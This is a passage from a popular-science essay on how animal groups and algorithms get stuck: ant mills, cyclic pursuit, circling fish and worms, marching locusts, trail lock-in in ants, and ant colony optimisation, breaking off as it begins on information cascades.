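Beebe's mill ended when one exhausted ant left the loop and several others followed her. In the simulation by Malíčková and colleagues, random turns can break up a mill in a similar way. But the estimate of scent makes the escape from Beebe's mill puzzling. Even one ant per metre, running at the speed of those in the trough, would maintain more than 700 deposits at each point of a loop, while a stray lays a single fresh one. If ants always took the stronger scent, none should have followed her. They may have been responding to her body ahead of them, or to the freshness of her trail. Tired ants may also have been laying less scent, or scent may fade much faster on the forest floor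 than in a trough. We can't tell which from Beebe's account, or from Franks's ants, which had no room to stray.

Rain may both start and interrupt mills. At Kartabo it thinned the column almost to nothing for an hour, and then the ants resumed the same circle. According to the estimate, evaporation alone would have left 73% of the scent after an hour without traffic, and the rain evidently left enough of that for the ants to follow the loop again. A longer or heavier storm might wash the loop away, but it would also leave the ants huddled with no trail, which is probably how Schneirla's mill began.

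Evaporation does little while the ants keep walking, because they replace the scent that disappears. It matters only when fewer ants are left, and even then it is slow. If all 40 ants were lifted out of the trough after many hours of circling, the scent would take about four hours to fall to the level it had reached after the first hour. Ants that dropped out of a mill to rest could therefore find the loop still strongly marked when they started again. Evaporation is the only one of the four ways out that Franks and his colleagues' experiments provide evidence about, but they inferred it from how fast the ants ran and didn't test whether a mill breaks up as its scent fades.

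A mill usually begins when a group loses the main trail, so meeting that trail again could give the ants a way home. But the mill could also draw ants off the trail. In Mokhtari and colleagues' simulation, the mill took agents from the trail until no trail was left. The estimate suggests that the outcome depends on the number of ants per metre, because the busier path carries more scent. A crowded raid column might therefore rescue ants from a thin loop, while a dense mill might draw ants off a sparse trail. An experimenter could test this by letting a mill form on open ground and then guiding a working trail past its edge.

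## Groups that react only to neighbours: circling fish and worms, marching locusts

A group whose members respond only to one another can circle without a trail. The simplest example is cyclic pursuit, in which each agent chases the next and the last chases the first. The agents may meet at a point or settle into a circle, depending on how sharply they can turn.

### Chasing in a ring

If four beetles start at the corners of a square with 1-metre sides, and each walks straight towards the next at 1 centimetre a second, they stay at the corners of a square that rotates as it shrinks. Each beetle's target always walks at right angles to the line between them, so the target's movement doesn't change the gap. The pursuer therefore closes the 100 centimetres at its full speed, and all four beetles meet in the middle after 100 seconds.

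In *Formations of Vehicles in Cyclic Pursuit* (2004), Marshall, Broucke and Francis trace the puzzle to Edouard Lucas, who asked in 1877 what paths three dogs would take if they chased one another from the corners of an equilateral triangle. Henri Brocard answered three years later that they would run along logarithmic spirals and meet at a single point. Agents that start at random positions also meet at a single point, and the chance that one of them catches its target before then is zero.

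A ring with more agents shrinks more slowly, because each target is almost straight ahead and walking away. If n beetles are evenly spaced round a circle and walk at speed v, the radius shrinks at v sin(π/n). Forty beetles that started on the circle through the corners of the same square would take about 15 minutes to meet, and would look much like a mill for most of that time.

Real animals and wheeled robots can't turn instantly. In *Unicycles in Cyclic Pursuit*, the same three engineers studied agents that move at constant speed v and steer towards their targets. Each agent turns at a rate of kα, where α is the angle between its heading and the direction of its target, and the steering gain k sets how strongly it reacts to that angle. In simulations, these agents ended up evenly spaced on a circle.

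Some geometry gives the size of the circle. When n agents are evenly spaced and moving round it, each sees the next at an angle of π/n from its own heading, so it turns at a rate of kπ/n. To stay on a circle of radius r, it must turn at a rate of v/r. The two rates are equal when

r = vn/(kπ).

Ten agents moving at 1 centimetre a second with a gain of 1 per second would circle at a radius of about 3.2 centimetres. A higher gain makes the circle smaller. This fits the beetles, which turn instantly and end at a point. Adding agents makes the circle larger but no more crowded, because each agent always has a stretch of 2v/k to itself, or 2 centimetres in this example.

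The agents will keep to such a circle only if they return to it after a small disturbance, a property that engineers call local stability. When each agent chases its immediate neighbour round the ring, Marshall and colleagues proved that the circle is locally stable for any number of agents and any positive gain. The agents can also settle into a star pattern, in which each one's target is d places ahead and the radius is vn/(kπd). This circle is stable only if d is no more than half of n and

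cos(2π(d − 1)/n) > 2 tan x / [x(1 + x tan x)] − 1, where x = πd/n.

When d is 1, the left side equals 1 and the right side is always smaller. A pattern with d = 2 is stable with four or more agents, but d = 3 requires at least 10, d = 4 at least 21 and d = 5 at least 54. No pattern with a larger d is stable. Two simulations of seven agents used the same speed and gain and differed only in where the agents started. The agents settled into the pattern with d = 1 in one run and d = 2 in the other.

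A different steering rule can make the circle much more fragile. Yao, Yao and Hu (2025), in *An Emergence-Oriented Approach to Cyclic Pursuit*, describe a variant in which agents go faster when their targets are further away. The circle then lasts only if the speed and steering gains are in one exact ratio; otherwise it slowly expands or shrinks.

Cyclic pursuit is limited as a model of animals mainly because it fixes in advance who follows whom, with the followers already in a closed ring. Fabre's caterpillars came close to this arrangement once their leader had caught up with the last in line. A fish in a school has many neighbours and no assigned target, so a model of fish has to explain how a ring could form.

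### A small change in alignment

*Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups* (Couzin, Krause and colleagues, 2002) describes a zone model in which each simulated animal responds to nearby neighbours. The animal turns away from any neighbour in a small zone immediately around it. If that zone is empty, it aligns its heading with those of neighbours in a middle zone and moves towards neighbours in an outer zone. It can't sense anything in a cone-shaped region behind it.

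The main simulations used 100 animals moving in three dimensions at a constant 3 units a second, with a small random error in their steering. One unit is the radius of the innermost zone. Like the agents in cyclic pursuit, the animals could not turn on the spot. They could turn by at most 40 degrees a second, so their tightest circle had a radius of about 4.3 units.

The researchers kept the outer edge of the attraction zone at 14 units and gradually widened the alignment zone. When the alignment zone's edge was about 1 unit from each animal, the animals hardly aligned and formed a disordered swarm, like a cloud of midges. As the edge approached 1.5 units, the group abruptly began to rotate round an empty centre. Beyond about 2.5 units, the ring broke up and the animals travelled together in one direction.

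Delcourt and colleagues explain the ring by the different ranges of attraction and alignment. Attraction acts over a long distance and pulls every animal towards the middle of the group. Alignment acts over a short distance, so neighbours move the same way but the whole group can't settle on one heading. Rotation is compatible with both attraction and short-range alignment. If alignment reaches further, the whole group can settle on one heading and move off.

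The blind region behind each animal also helps rings form. When Couzin and colleagues let the animals sense in every direction, rings formed under only a very small range of settings. The blind region probably helps because it makes each animal respond mostly to those ahead of and beside it, which is more like pursuit.

The researchers then ran the change in reverse, starting with a travelling group and narrowing the alignment zone. The group kept travelling until the edge of the zone fell below 1.5 units, then collapsed into a swarm without forming a ring. So with the edge at 2 units, the same animals following the same rules would rotate if they had previously been a swarm and travel if they had already been travelling.

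Couzin and colleagues call this collective memory, although no animal in the model remembers anything. The group's past affects its behaviour only through the animals' current positions and headings. A temporary change can therefore have a lasting effect. If the animals in a ring widened their alignment zones to 3 units and then narrowed them back to 2, they would stop circling for good.

Later work has found similar effects elsewhere. In simulations of starlings, *A mechanistic understanding of collective escape in starling flocks* found that the same rules could maintain either a compact ball or a wide, loose flock, depending on the flock's earlier density. It also cites evidence that army ants' living bridges contain more ants when a gap has shrunk to a given size than when it has widened to that size.

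The evidence for lasting memory is weaker in real fish. Delcourt and colleagues describe long recordings that Tunstrøm and his team made of golden shiners, which are small freshwater fish. Undisturbed shoals switched frequently between swarming, milling and travelling, and a mill lasted for seconds or minutes. The fish could apparently switch without a change in their surroundings or their rules. If chance can move a shoal from one state to another so quickly, its past probably doesn't constrain it for long. The tank walls also influenced the switches, so fish in open water might behave differently.

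A mill does not necessarily end when one fish leaves it. *Applying collective motion models to study discordant individual behaviours* examined simulated mills in which single fish turned round, swam against the others for a while and then rejoined the rotation. These reversals were fairly common, and there was no evidence that they caused mills to break up. The group usually turned the stray back, whereas Beebe's ants followed a stray out of their loop.

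### When circling is harmful

A ring of fish in open water loses very little if it breaks up after a minute, and the fish might even benefit from milling. Couzin and colleagues suggest that milling lets fish stay in one place while they keep moving, which some species must do to breathe, and that fish might save energy by swimming in one another's slipstreams. Delcourt and colleagues point out that few species have to swim to breathe, so the need to breathe can't explain most fish mills.

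Protection from predators is another possible benefit, but simulations have given conflicting results. In one that Delcourt and colleagues review, slow groups capable of milling evolved under attack, but milling itself did not change how many prey the predators caught. In another, in which prey couldn't dodge, mills and travelling schools both survived much better than swarms. As of that 2016 review, better access to food was the only proposed benefit of circling that had empirical support.

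Some of that support comes from the tadpoles of the Mexican spadefoot toad, which feed in slowly rotating groups of several hundred. Their tails create a current that lifts food from the bottom of the pond. Other tadpoles turn to face the current and join in, which strengthens it. Hungry groups form these mills more often than well-fed ones, as expected if circling helps them eat.

Circling may benefit the beach worm *Symsagittifera roscoffensis* in a different way. The worm is about 3 millimetres long and lives on nutrients from algae inside its body, so it needs sunlight. At low tide, colonies of millions come up through the sand into shallow pools. In earlier laboratory experiments, the worms swam in small aligned groups when they were sparse and formed mills when there were more of them. Some scientists doubted that they behaved this way outside the laboratory.

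Sendova-Franks, Franks and Worley (2018), in *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach*, looked for mills on the north coast of Guernsey. They photographed the sand around ten marked boulders once a day for five days and saw four mills, two of them by chance outside the sampling periods. The filmed mills were in water about 5 millimetres deep and included a pair side by side, each 20 to 30 millimetres across, rotating in opposite directions.

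The researchers suggest that a mill works like a winch. Worms join at the outer edge, and those already circling move inwards to avoid them. Eventually the worms in the middle run out of room to swim, so they stop. The result would be a dense mat in which the algae could absorb as much light as possible. This fits the filmed mills, the smallest of which had an empty centre while the larger ones were full.

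The full centres support the idea that mills pack worms together, but they don't show that packing helps the worms. Sendova-Franks and colleagues take the fact that mills are fairly common as further support, but mills could be common even if they were only a by-product. Fortune, Worley and colleagues (2020), in *The fluid dynamics of collective vortex structures of plant-animal worms*, still described the light-gathering function as a hypothesis. A direct test would compare how much the algae photosynthesise when worms form a mat by milling and when they are prevented from doing so.

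Fortune and colleagues studied how a mill moves the water around it by putting about 10,000 worms in dishes 10 centimetres wide and adding drops of dye. The worms push water backwards as they swim, so the water around one anticlockwise mill flowed clockwise. This flow makes a mill drift slowly round the centre of the dish and affects where a second mill forms. Worms in a mill therefore influence others through the water as well as by direct contact, but the currents fade, unlike the lasting scent trail that can hold army ants in a loop.

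How much circling harms animals depends mainly on what it keeps them from getting. An army ant in a mill uses up energy, finds no prey and doesn't return to her colony. A worm in a sunlit pool carries its food supply with it, a tadpole's circling brings food within reach, and fish usually stop before they miss much.

### Bands in which neighbours bite

Young desert locusts can't fly. They march in bands that may be enormous, destroying crops along the way. Mormon crickets, large flightless insects of western North America, form similar bands. In both species, marching insects may eat those in front of or behind them.

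Stephen Simpson and his colleagues studied this danger in Mormon crickets in 2006. The marching crickets were short of protein and salt, and other crickets were a major source of both. Crickets became less cannibalistic when the researchers gave them enough protein and salt, and the protein also made them walk less. When the researchers prevented some crickets from moving normally, others in the band were much more likely to eat them. A hungry cricket that keeps walking may therefore find food and is less likely to be eaten.

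In 2008, Sepideh Bazazi and colleagues reported an experiment in which they cut the nerves that let desert locusts feel contact on the abdomen. In groups, these locusts were less likely to start moving and suffered more cannibalism, but the operation made no difference to locusts on their own. Blocking a locust's view to the rear also made it less likely to march. Bites and the sight of others coming up behind evidently set locusts moving. A locust that moves away from the one behind it comes up behind another, which moves in turn, so the movement spreads by positive feedback.

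This explains why the insects move, but not why they move in the same direction. In experiments published in 2006, Jerome Buhl and his colleagues put different numbers of young locusts in a ring-shaped arena, with densities of 2 to 62 moving locusts per square metre. At low densities the locusts moved in both directions round the ring, but at higher densities they marched together, and denser groups reversed direction less often.

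The result seemed to confirm a prediction from physics. In the simplest models of collective motion, each particle moves at a constant speed and lines up with its neighbours, with some error. The errors keep the group disordered when each particle has few neighbours, but average out when it has many, so the whole group lines up. Locusts became a standard example of this process, and *Locust Collective Motion and Its Modeling* (Ariel and Ayali, 2015) reviews the many models of their motion.

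### Do marching locusts align?

Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts*, dispute this explanation. In field experiments in Kenya during the large outbreak of 2020, they removed one sense at a time from individual locusts, put the insects back into a marching band and watched where they went. The 89 locusts with clipped antennae, which could no longer smell normally, marched with the band. So did 54 that couldn't detect the polarisation of light. But 114 blinded locusts walked in random directions even though others were bumping into them, so contact can make a locust walk but doesn't determine its direction.

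The team then studied sighted locusts in virtual reality. Each animal walked freely on a device that kept it in place, surrounded by projected images of marching locusts. In a real band, density and alignment tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell which one an individual responds to. In the virtual band, the researchers could vary the density from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre without changing how well its members were aligned. Across 421 trials, how closely the real locusts aligned with the band depended strongly on how orderly it was, and they followed even sparse bands if the members all marched the same way. Density had no significant effect.

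This seems to contradict Buhl's experiment, so Sayin and colleagues reanalysed his data. After allowing for statistical effects of group size, they found no link between alignment and density there either. The reanalysis was needed because the researchers had set the order of the virtual band. Their virtual experiments could therefore show how one locust responds to an orderly group, but not how a disordered group first becomes orderly, and high density might still have helped with that step.

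A further experiment tested whether locusts copy the direction of their neighbours at all. The researchers placed each locust midway between two virtual bands marching in parallel, either 8 or 50 centimetres away on each side. In a standard model, the attraction to the left and right should roughly cancel out, so the locust should align with the bands and march alongside them. Instead, the locusts mostly turned towards one band or the other, at right angles to the direction of the march.

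Sayin and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that locusts join a march because they automatically turn with anything that sweeps across their field of view. They compared locusts raised in groups with locusts raised alone, which normally avoid other locusts. Both kinds turned with a pattern of moving dots, the solitary ones slightly more strongly, but only those raised in groups marched with a virtual band. The automatic response therefore can't be what makes locusts join a march.

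Sayin and colleagues propose that locusts steer towards other locusts. In their model, each neighbour produces activity in a ring of nerve cells, at the point that matches its direction. These points of activity compete, and the locust heads in the direction that wins. When two virtual locusts marched ahead close together, a real locust followed a path between them. When they were further apart, it chose one, as the model had predicted. A band moving away in front was enough to make a locust march with it. In an arena, 2,000 real locusts also tended to follow those just ahead.

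If this is right, marching locusts are more like the agents in cyclic pursuit than like the particles of the standard models. Those agents don't copy one another's headings either, yet they end up going the same way round a circle. A locust that keeps chasing a neighbour ahead will usually end up walking in the same direction as that neighbour, so the whole band can look aligned without any locust trying to align.

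Iain Couzin, who led the work on the zone model, also co-wrote this study, which lists that model among those that can't account for marching locusts. The finding doesn't rule out alignment in other animals. *Anisotropic interaction and motion states of locusts in a hopper band* cites observations of starlings and golden shiners as support for models with alignment. The zone model may still describe how fish form a ring, but locusts don't necessarily follow the same rules just because their groups look similar from above.

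The evidence for cannibalism is also compatible with the new results. Blinded locusts in Kenya kept walking, which Sayin and colleagues attribute to contact with others and the need to avoid being eaten. A locust could keep moving to avoid bites from behind and steer by the sight of another locust ahead.

### Who gains from staying in the band

The clearest losers are the insects that others eat, especially those that are slow, injured or unable to sense an approach from behind. The cannibals gain protein and salt. The rest use energy on the march but may reach new feeding grounds. Farmers in the band's path lose crops whether or not the band does well.

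Leaving the band is also dangerous. In 2005, Gregory Sword, Patrick Lorch and Darryl Gwynne reported tracking Mormon crickets with small radio transmitters and finding that predators killed those separated from the band much more often than those that stayed in it. An insect may therefore be safer in the band, despite the risk of being eaten by its neighbours, than alone and exposed to birds and other predators.

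A marching band is a less clear case of collective failure than an ant mill, because locusts and crickets, unlike army ant workers, can gain by eating one another. It is also uncertain whether they would do better to stop or scatter, since stopping might exhaust the food around them and scattering might let predators take more of them. Simpson's feeding experiments suggest that more protein and salt in the habitat would reduce both the marching and the cannibalism. Where these are scarce, a cricket that stops on its own risks being eaten by the hungry crickets behind it.

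## How reinforcement holds a group to a worse choice

Lock-in occurs when reinforcement of an early choice keeps a group from switching to a better one. It happens easily in ants that recruit one another by scent, but it harms them much less than a mill does. They still bring food home, but by a longer path or from a poorer source than necessary. Researchers can produce lock-in in the laboratory with a nest, some food and a forked bridge, and a short formula describes it well.

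### Two branches of equal length

In 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues in Brussels published an experiment in which a bridge with two equal branches connected a colony of Argentine ants (*Linepithema humile*) to food. *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, 1999) describes how traffic fluctuated between the branches before most of the ants converged on one. The bridge had no scent at first, so the early ants chose at random. By chance, a few more of them took one branch, their scent attracted others, and the difference grew.

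In the model of this experiment, the chance that the next ant takes branch A is

P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ],

where A and B are the numbers of ants that have already used each branch. These numbers stand in for the scent, on the assumption that every ant leaves the same amount and none of it evaporates. Dorigo and colleagues consider this plausible for an experiment that lasts about an hour. The constant k sets how much scent it takes to influence an ant, because an unmarked branch counts as if k ants had already crossed it. The exponent n sets how sharply the ants respond to a difference. Simulations agreed with the real colonies when k was about 20 and n about 2.

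With those values, the first ant to cross has very little influence, since the next ant follows her only 52% of the time. If 60 ants have used A and 40 have used B, the next ant chooses A with probability 80² / (80² + 60²), or 0.64. That is higher than A's 60% share of past traffic, so A's lead tends to grow.

Early leads tend to shrink instead. When 12 of the first 20 ants have taken A, which is also 60%, the chance that the next ant takes it is only 57%. Small leads start to grow after 2k/(n − 1) crossings, or 40 with these values. The colony could easily settle on either branch during the first few dozen crossings, and it becomes more and more committed to one after that.

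Lock-in also depends on n being greater than 1. If n were 1, a branch with 60 of the first 100 ants would attract only 57% of the next ones. Traffic would usually settle into a stable split, with each branch keeping between 35% and 65% of the ants. With n at 2, if ants kept crossing forever, they would eventually all take the same branch.

The form of the rule came from experiments on trail following, but the modellers chose k and n to fit the data. Ants following a somewhat different rule might produce the same traffic, so the exact percentages matter less than how the lead grows.

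### A shortcut that opens late

A colony loses nothing by settling on one of two equally long branches. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss et al. (1989) made one branch longer than the other. When both branches were open from the start, most colonies settled on the shorter one.

This can happen without any ant comparing the two lengths. Ants that take the short branch by chance reach the food first and are the first to start home. At the fork beside the food, they find more scent on the short branch, because few ants have yet arrived by the long one. Argentine ants lay scent in both directions, so their return trips add more to the short branch. Dorigo and colleagues point out that the bridge experiments were tightly constrained, and that nobody had proved that ants find the shortest path in general.

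The short branch has this head start only if both branches open at the same time. When Goss and colleagues opened the short branch after the ants had established a trail on the long one, the colony mostly kept using the long branch.

The choice rule explains why. If 500 ants have used the long branch and none the short one, the chance that the next ant stays on the long branch is 520² / (520² + 20²), or 0.9985. That leaves the short branch a chance of about 1.5 in a thousand, which falls further as each ant that stays on the long branch strengthens it. According to the rule, there is a 46% chance that no ant would ever take the short branch. If it had opened after only 20 crossings, the next ant would have had a one in five chance of taking it.

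This case of collective failure is better controlled than any mill, because the ants, the bridge and the rule are the same in both versions of the experiment and only the timing differs. The ants lose time and energy by walking farther.

Evaporation, which the rule leaves out, wouldn't necessarily free the colony from the old trail. If the scent lost half its strength every 30 minutes and ten ants crossed each minute, the old trail would level off at about 430 single-ant deposits instead of growing without limit. A new branch would still get only about two ants in a thousand, or one every 50 minutes, and each ant's mark would lose more than half its strength before the next ant arrived.

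Army ant trails also fork naturally during raids. In the 1991 study that included the artificial mills, Nigel Franks and his colleagues saw one branch of a fork take almost all the traffic within about an hour. If scent fades as slowly on the forest floor as it seemed to in those mills, the other branch was still quite strongly scented when the ants deserted it, so they probably left because the busier branch's scent had become stronger, as on the bridge.

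A natural fork is a weaker test than a bridge because one branch may lead to more prey. Franks and his colleagues found that where ants catch prey affects the shape of a raid, and that moving the prey could make *Eciton burchellii* raid in a form more typical of other army ants. One-sided traffic at a fork could therefore result from lock-in, a sensible response to prey, or both.

### Ants that turn back

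The black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, has another way of favouring short paths. In *Trails and U-turns in the selection of a path* (Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss, 1992), a large majority of foragers in laboratory colonies consistently ended up on the shorter of two paths between the nest and a foraging area. The researchers compared mathematical models with the experiments to explain the choice.

Some ants made U-turns partway along a path, and how many did so depended on the path's shape and length and on the strength of the trail. Laying scent in both directions, which gives the short branch its head start in the Argentine ant, contributed much less than these U-turns. The ants also laid different amounts of scent depending on the path's shape. These effects produced small differences in traffic, which trail laying and following then amplified.

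The foragers had no significant tendency to repeat the path they had used before, so individual habits alone didn't explain the colony's preference.

U-turns could help a colony find a shortcut that opens late, but only if they were common enough to weaken the old trail. An ant that turns back on the long branch doesn't reinforce the rest of it, and she has to choose again when she reaches the fork. This second choice makes little difference while ants still choose the old trail more than 99% of the time.

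### A richer feeder that appears late

An ant can judge the shape of a path while she is on it, but she can't tell from a trail to weak sugar that there is stronger sugar elsewhere. In *Le recrutement de masse* (1987), Beckers, Deneubourg and Pasteels tested whether colonies could switch when a better source appeared. They gave each colony a weak sugar solution, waited until the number of ants feeding there had levelled off, then added a second solution ten times as strong.

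*Lasius niger* scouts soon found the strong sugar solution, drank from it and laid a trail home, but this trail was too faint to compete with the established one. Recruits leaving the nest were already on the trail to the weak solution before they could respond to the new scent, and the colony never switched. When the researchers offered both solutions at the same time, the colony preferred the stronger one, just as the ants on the bridge could make the better choice only if both options were there from the start.

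The team ran the test on five species, which recruit nestmates in different ways:

| Species | How foragers recruit nestmates | After the stronger sugar appeared |
|---|---|---|
| *Lasius niger* | Scent trail alone | Stayed with the weak sugar |
| Argentine ant | Scent trail alone | Stayed with the weak sugar |
| *Tetramorium caespitum* | Leading small groups, then a scent trail | Switched |
| *Myrmica sabuleti* | Leading small groups, then a scent trail | Switched |
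| *Leptothorax unifasciatus* | Leading one nestmate at a time | Split about equally |

In *Tetramorium*, the first groups set out for the strong sugar about ten minutes after it appeared. Each group's leader remembered where the sugar was and could take the group there despite the competing trail. As more ants learned of the new source, they reinforced its trail until the trail could attract recruits without a leader. Beckers and colleagues argue that the leader's memory protects a new discovery while a scent trail alone would be too weak to survive.

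Memory can also keep a colony from switching to a better food source. *Leptothorax* foragers led nestmates to the stronger sugar source soon after it appeared, but the colony kept using both sources about equally. The researchers think this was because each forager kept returning to the source she already knew.

*Tetramorium* and *Lasius* are fairly similar. Both live in colonies of about 5,000 workers, often in the same habitats, and both take whatever food they find. But for practical reasons their setups differed. The two species that switched had their nest in a corner of the foraging area, while the two that stayed with the weak sugar reached the area over a bridge. A bridge makes every recruit enter at the same point, where the old trail may be hard to avoid. Leadership is a convincing explanation, particularly since the researchers saw groups heading for the new source, but it would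 take an experiment with identical layouts to show how much of the difference leadership accounts for.

A species that can switch to a better food source may still forage unevenly. De Biseau, Deneubourg and Pasteels (1991), in *Du recrutement alimentaire aux decisions collectives*, found that *Myrmica sabuleti* generally concentrates on one of two large sugar sources and underuses the other. This is lock-in only if the colony can't leave that source for a better one.

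In experiments by Grüter and colleagues, even *Lasius niger* colonies moved most of their foragers to a better feeder added later, provided that ants got in one another's way at the old one. A simulation produced the same result without scent decay. Each extra recruit to a crowded feeder brings less benefit, so the old trail loses some of its advantage. Whether *Lasius niger* stays with poor food may therefore depend partly on how many ants can drink at once.

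Beckers and colleagues also doubt that inertia is always a disadvantage. Some ants feed for long periods on honeydew from aphid colonies, which are large and fairly stable sources, so a colony can gain by committing many workers to one trail. In the experiment, a few ants also kept visiting the strong sugar, and they could have recruited the rest of the colony if the weak source had run out. The experiment measured the loss from failing to switch, but not the benefit of having these few ants in reserve or of keeping to one trail when food is stable.

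### Artificial ants that repeat one route

Computer scientists have built the same feedback into a method called ant colony optimisation. Marco Dorigo introduced the first version, Ant System, in the early 1990s and tested it on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once. Each artificial ant is a procedure that builds a complete tour, one city at a time. The chance that it goes next to a particular unvisited city is proportional to

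τ^α × (1/d)^β,

where τ is the amount of artificial scent on the road to that city and d is the road's length. The exponents α and β set how much the scent and the length count. After every ant has finished, the program evaporates part of the scent on all roads. Each ant then adds scent to the roads it used, and shorter tours earn more.

The exponent α works like n in the bridge formula, but Ant System has no equivalent of k, which makes an unmarked branch of the bridge always count as if 20 ants had used it. When the ants in Ant System stop using a road, it loses scent each round, and its chance of being chosen shrinks towards zero.

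This can lead to stagnation, in which all the ants build the same tour again and again and so can't find a better one. Stützle and Hoos (2000), in *MAX–MIN Ant System*, explain that it happens when one road out of each city has much more scent than the others. An ant makes so many choices that a small change in its chance of taking the favoured road greatly changes its chance of repeating the whole tour. On a tour of 100 cities, an ant that takes the favoured road 99.9% of the time at each city will repeat the whole tour about 90% of the time. At 97%, it will do so only about 5% of the time.

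Ant System performed about as well as other general-purpose methods on problems with up to 75 cities, but poorly on larger ones. An early improvement gave extra scent to the best tour found so far. A moderate amount helped, but with too much the ants settled early on a mediocre tour.

### Forgetting and trail limits

Ant System already included evaporation, which *Ant Colony Optimization* (Dorigo and Stützle, 2019) calls "a useful form of forgetting". Evaporation gradually removes the scent from roads that turned out badly. But it can't help once the ants have stagnated, because they renew the scent on their one tour in every round while the alternatives continue to fade. Evaporation doesn't break up a mill either, because the ants keep renewing the scent on the trail they are circling.

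Stützle and Hoos's MAX–MIN Ant System puts a lower and an upper limit on the scent of every road. It needs these limits because only one ant adds scent after each round, which concentrates the search much more strongly than in Ant System. That ant is either the one with the best tour of the round or the one with the best tour so far. Using the best tour so far is riskier because it may keep the ants close to a poor solution. The best tour of the round changes more often, so it spreads the scent over more roads.

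The upper limit comes from the balance between deposits and evaporation, as in the estimate of scent in the army ants' trough. If a share ρ of the scent survives each round and the best tour has length f, a road on that tour gains 1/f per round and can never hold more than

τ_max = 1 / [(1 − ρ)f]

in the long run. Stützle and Hoos set the upper limit at this value for the best tour found so far. Ordinary deposits can't push a road above it, so it does little to restrain the trails. Its main uses are to provide a starting value for every road and a reference point for the lower limit.

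The lower limit is what keeps the alternatives available. To set it, the designer decides how often an ant should rebuild the best tour once the search has settled. Call this chance p_best. With N cities, an ant has to keep to the favoured road about N times in a row, so its chance of doing so at each city must be p, the Nth root of p_best. It has N/2 roads to choose from on average. If the lengths of the roads have little influence, the lower limit is

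τ_min = τ_max(1 − p) / [(N/2 − 1)p].

Suppose there are 100 cities and the designer wants an ant to rebuild the best tour one time in 20. Then p, the chance that an ant follows the best tour at each city, must be about 0.97, and the weakest road must keep about 1/1,600 of the scent on the strongest. So little scent is enough because an ant chooses between the favoured road and, on average, 49 others. A typical ant leaves the best tour at about three of the 100 cities, so the ants keep trying variations on that tour even after the search has settled around it.

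A limit of this kind would also help the ants on the bridge. Their unmarked branch has a minimum attraction, but the old trail grows without limit, so the minimum eventually has almost no effect on their choice. If the stronger branch were at most ten times as attractive as the weaker one, about one ant in a hundred would still take a shortcut that opened late.

### What the repairs cost

Each repair slows the search. In the example with 100 cities, if 2% of the scent evaporates each round, a road that starts at the upper limit and earns no more scent takes about 366 rounds to fall to the lower limit. With 100 ants, that is more than 36,000 tours before the search can concentrate fully. If 20% evaporates each round, the road falls to the lower limit in 33 rounds, but the ants have much less time to discover whether it was any good. When all roads start with the same high level of scent, evaporation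 makes the ants settle, so faster evaporation can cause lock-in sooner.

The lower limit slows the final stage of the search. In the same example, 19 out of 20 ants build a tour other than the best one, and most of these tours are probably worse. A higher limit would produce more variety but waste more tours. If the lower limit equals the upper one, the scent has no influence and the ants choose roads only by length.

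Whether the benefit of small variations outweighs this drawback depends on the problem. For each of six travelling salesman problems with between 318 and 2,392 cities, Stützle and Hoos collected 2,500 tours that a standard procedure could not improve by replacing up to three roads. Shorter tours tended to share more roads with the best possible tour, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.63. In the 783-city problem, two collected tours differed on average in only about a third of their roads. Ants that concentrate on a good tour are therefore likely to be searching near the best one.

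Stützle and Hoos made the same check on the quadratic assignment problem, in which facilities must be placed so that goods travel as little as possible between them. When the distances and flows were random numbers, the correlation was only about 0.02. A good solution then gives almost no indication of where a better one might be, so they expected ant algorithms to perform rather poorly. Problems from practical applications generally had more structure, and the correlation reached 0.57 in one of them.

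With these changes, the MAX–MIN Ant System was among the best algorithms available in 2000 for both kinds of problem. Its performance was only partly due to the trail limits. The strongest versions also used local search, which improves each ant's solution by making small changes to it, and the ants mostly supplied good starting points for that search.

Other repairs interfere with the scent more directly. In Ant Colony System, a variant from 1996, each ant removes some scent from the roads it travels as it builds its tour. This makes other ants less likely to follow it, which delays agreement but keeps their tours varied. The MAX–MIN Ant System also sometimes resets all its trails. This frees the ants from a bad tour at once, but they lose what they have learned about good roads and have to settle slowly on a tour again.

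Some of these repairs also depend on information that no single ant has. The program compares the lengths of all finished tours to decide which ant may add scent, and uses the length of the best one to set the limits. Dorigo and Stützle call centralised steps like these "daemon actions". A colony of Argentine ants has no equivalent. An ant on the long branch senses only the scent near her, and after 500 crossings nearly all of that scent leads her the long way round.

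## How copying hides what members know

Some groups have the evidence they need, spread among their members, but fail to use it because the members copy one another. Argentine ants on the long branch of a bridge are different, since they have no evidence that the short branch is better. The business writer James Surowiecki makes the argument about copying in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), and his opening example is Beebe's ant mill.

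In *Chapter Three, Part I*, Surowiecki blames the mill on the ants' lack of independence: "an ant cannot act independently". He argues that people can, and that a group of people is much more likely to decide well if its members are independent, meaning relatively free from one another's influence. Independence keeps their mistakes from becoming correlated, so one person's error tends to cancel another's. Independent people are also more likely to bring in new information. His model of a wise crowd is a contest to guess the weight of an ox, which Francis Galton analysed in 1907. According to Science News' *Swarm Savvy*, the average of the 787 guesses was one pound below the correct weight of 1,198 pounds.

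The ant mill does not fit this pattern well, because nothing suggests that the circling ants knew the way to a nest and ignored it. An ant that left the circle might break the loop, as Beebe's stray did, but she would probably have no idea where to go. Surowiecki's argument requires a group whose members each know something useful, and economists have modeled such a group.

### Why copying becomes rational

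An information cascade is a run of decisions in which each agent copies earlier ones and ignores its own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how a cascade can start among people who reason perfectly.

Suppose people decide one after another whether to adopt a new crop. The crop is equally likely to be good for everyone or bad for everyone. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which is right 60% of the time. Each can also see what everyone before them chose, but not what evidence those people had.

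The first person follows their own evidence, so their choice reveals it. If the second person's evidence agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

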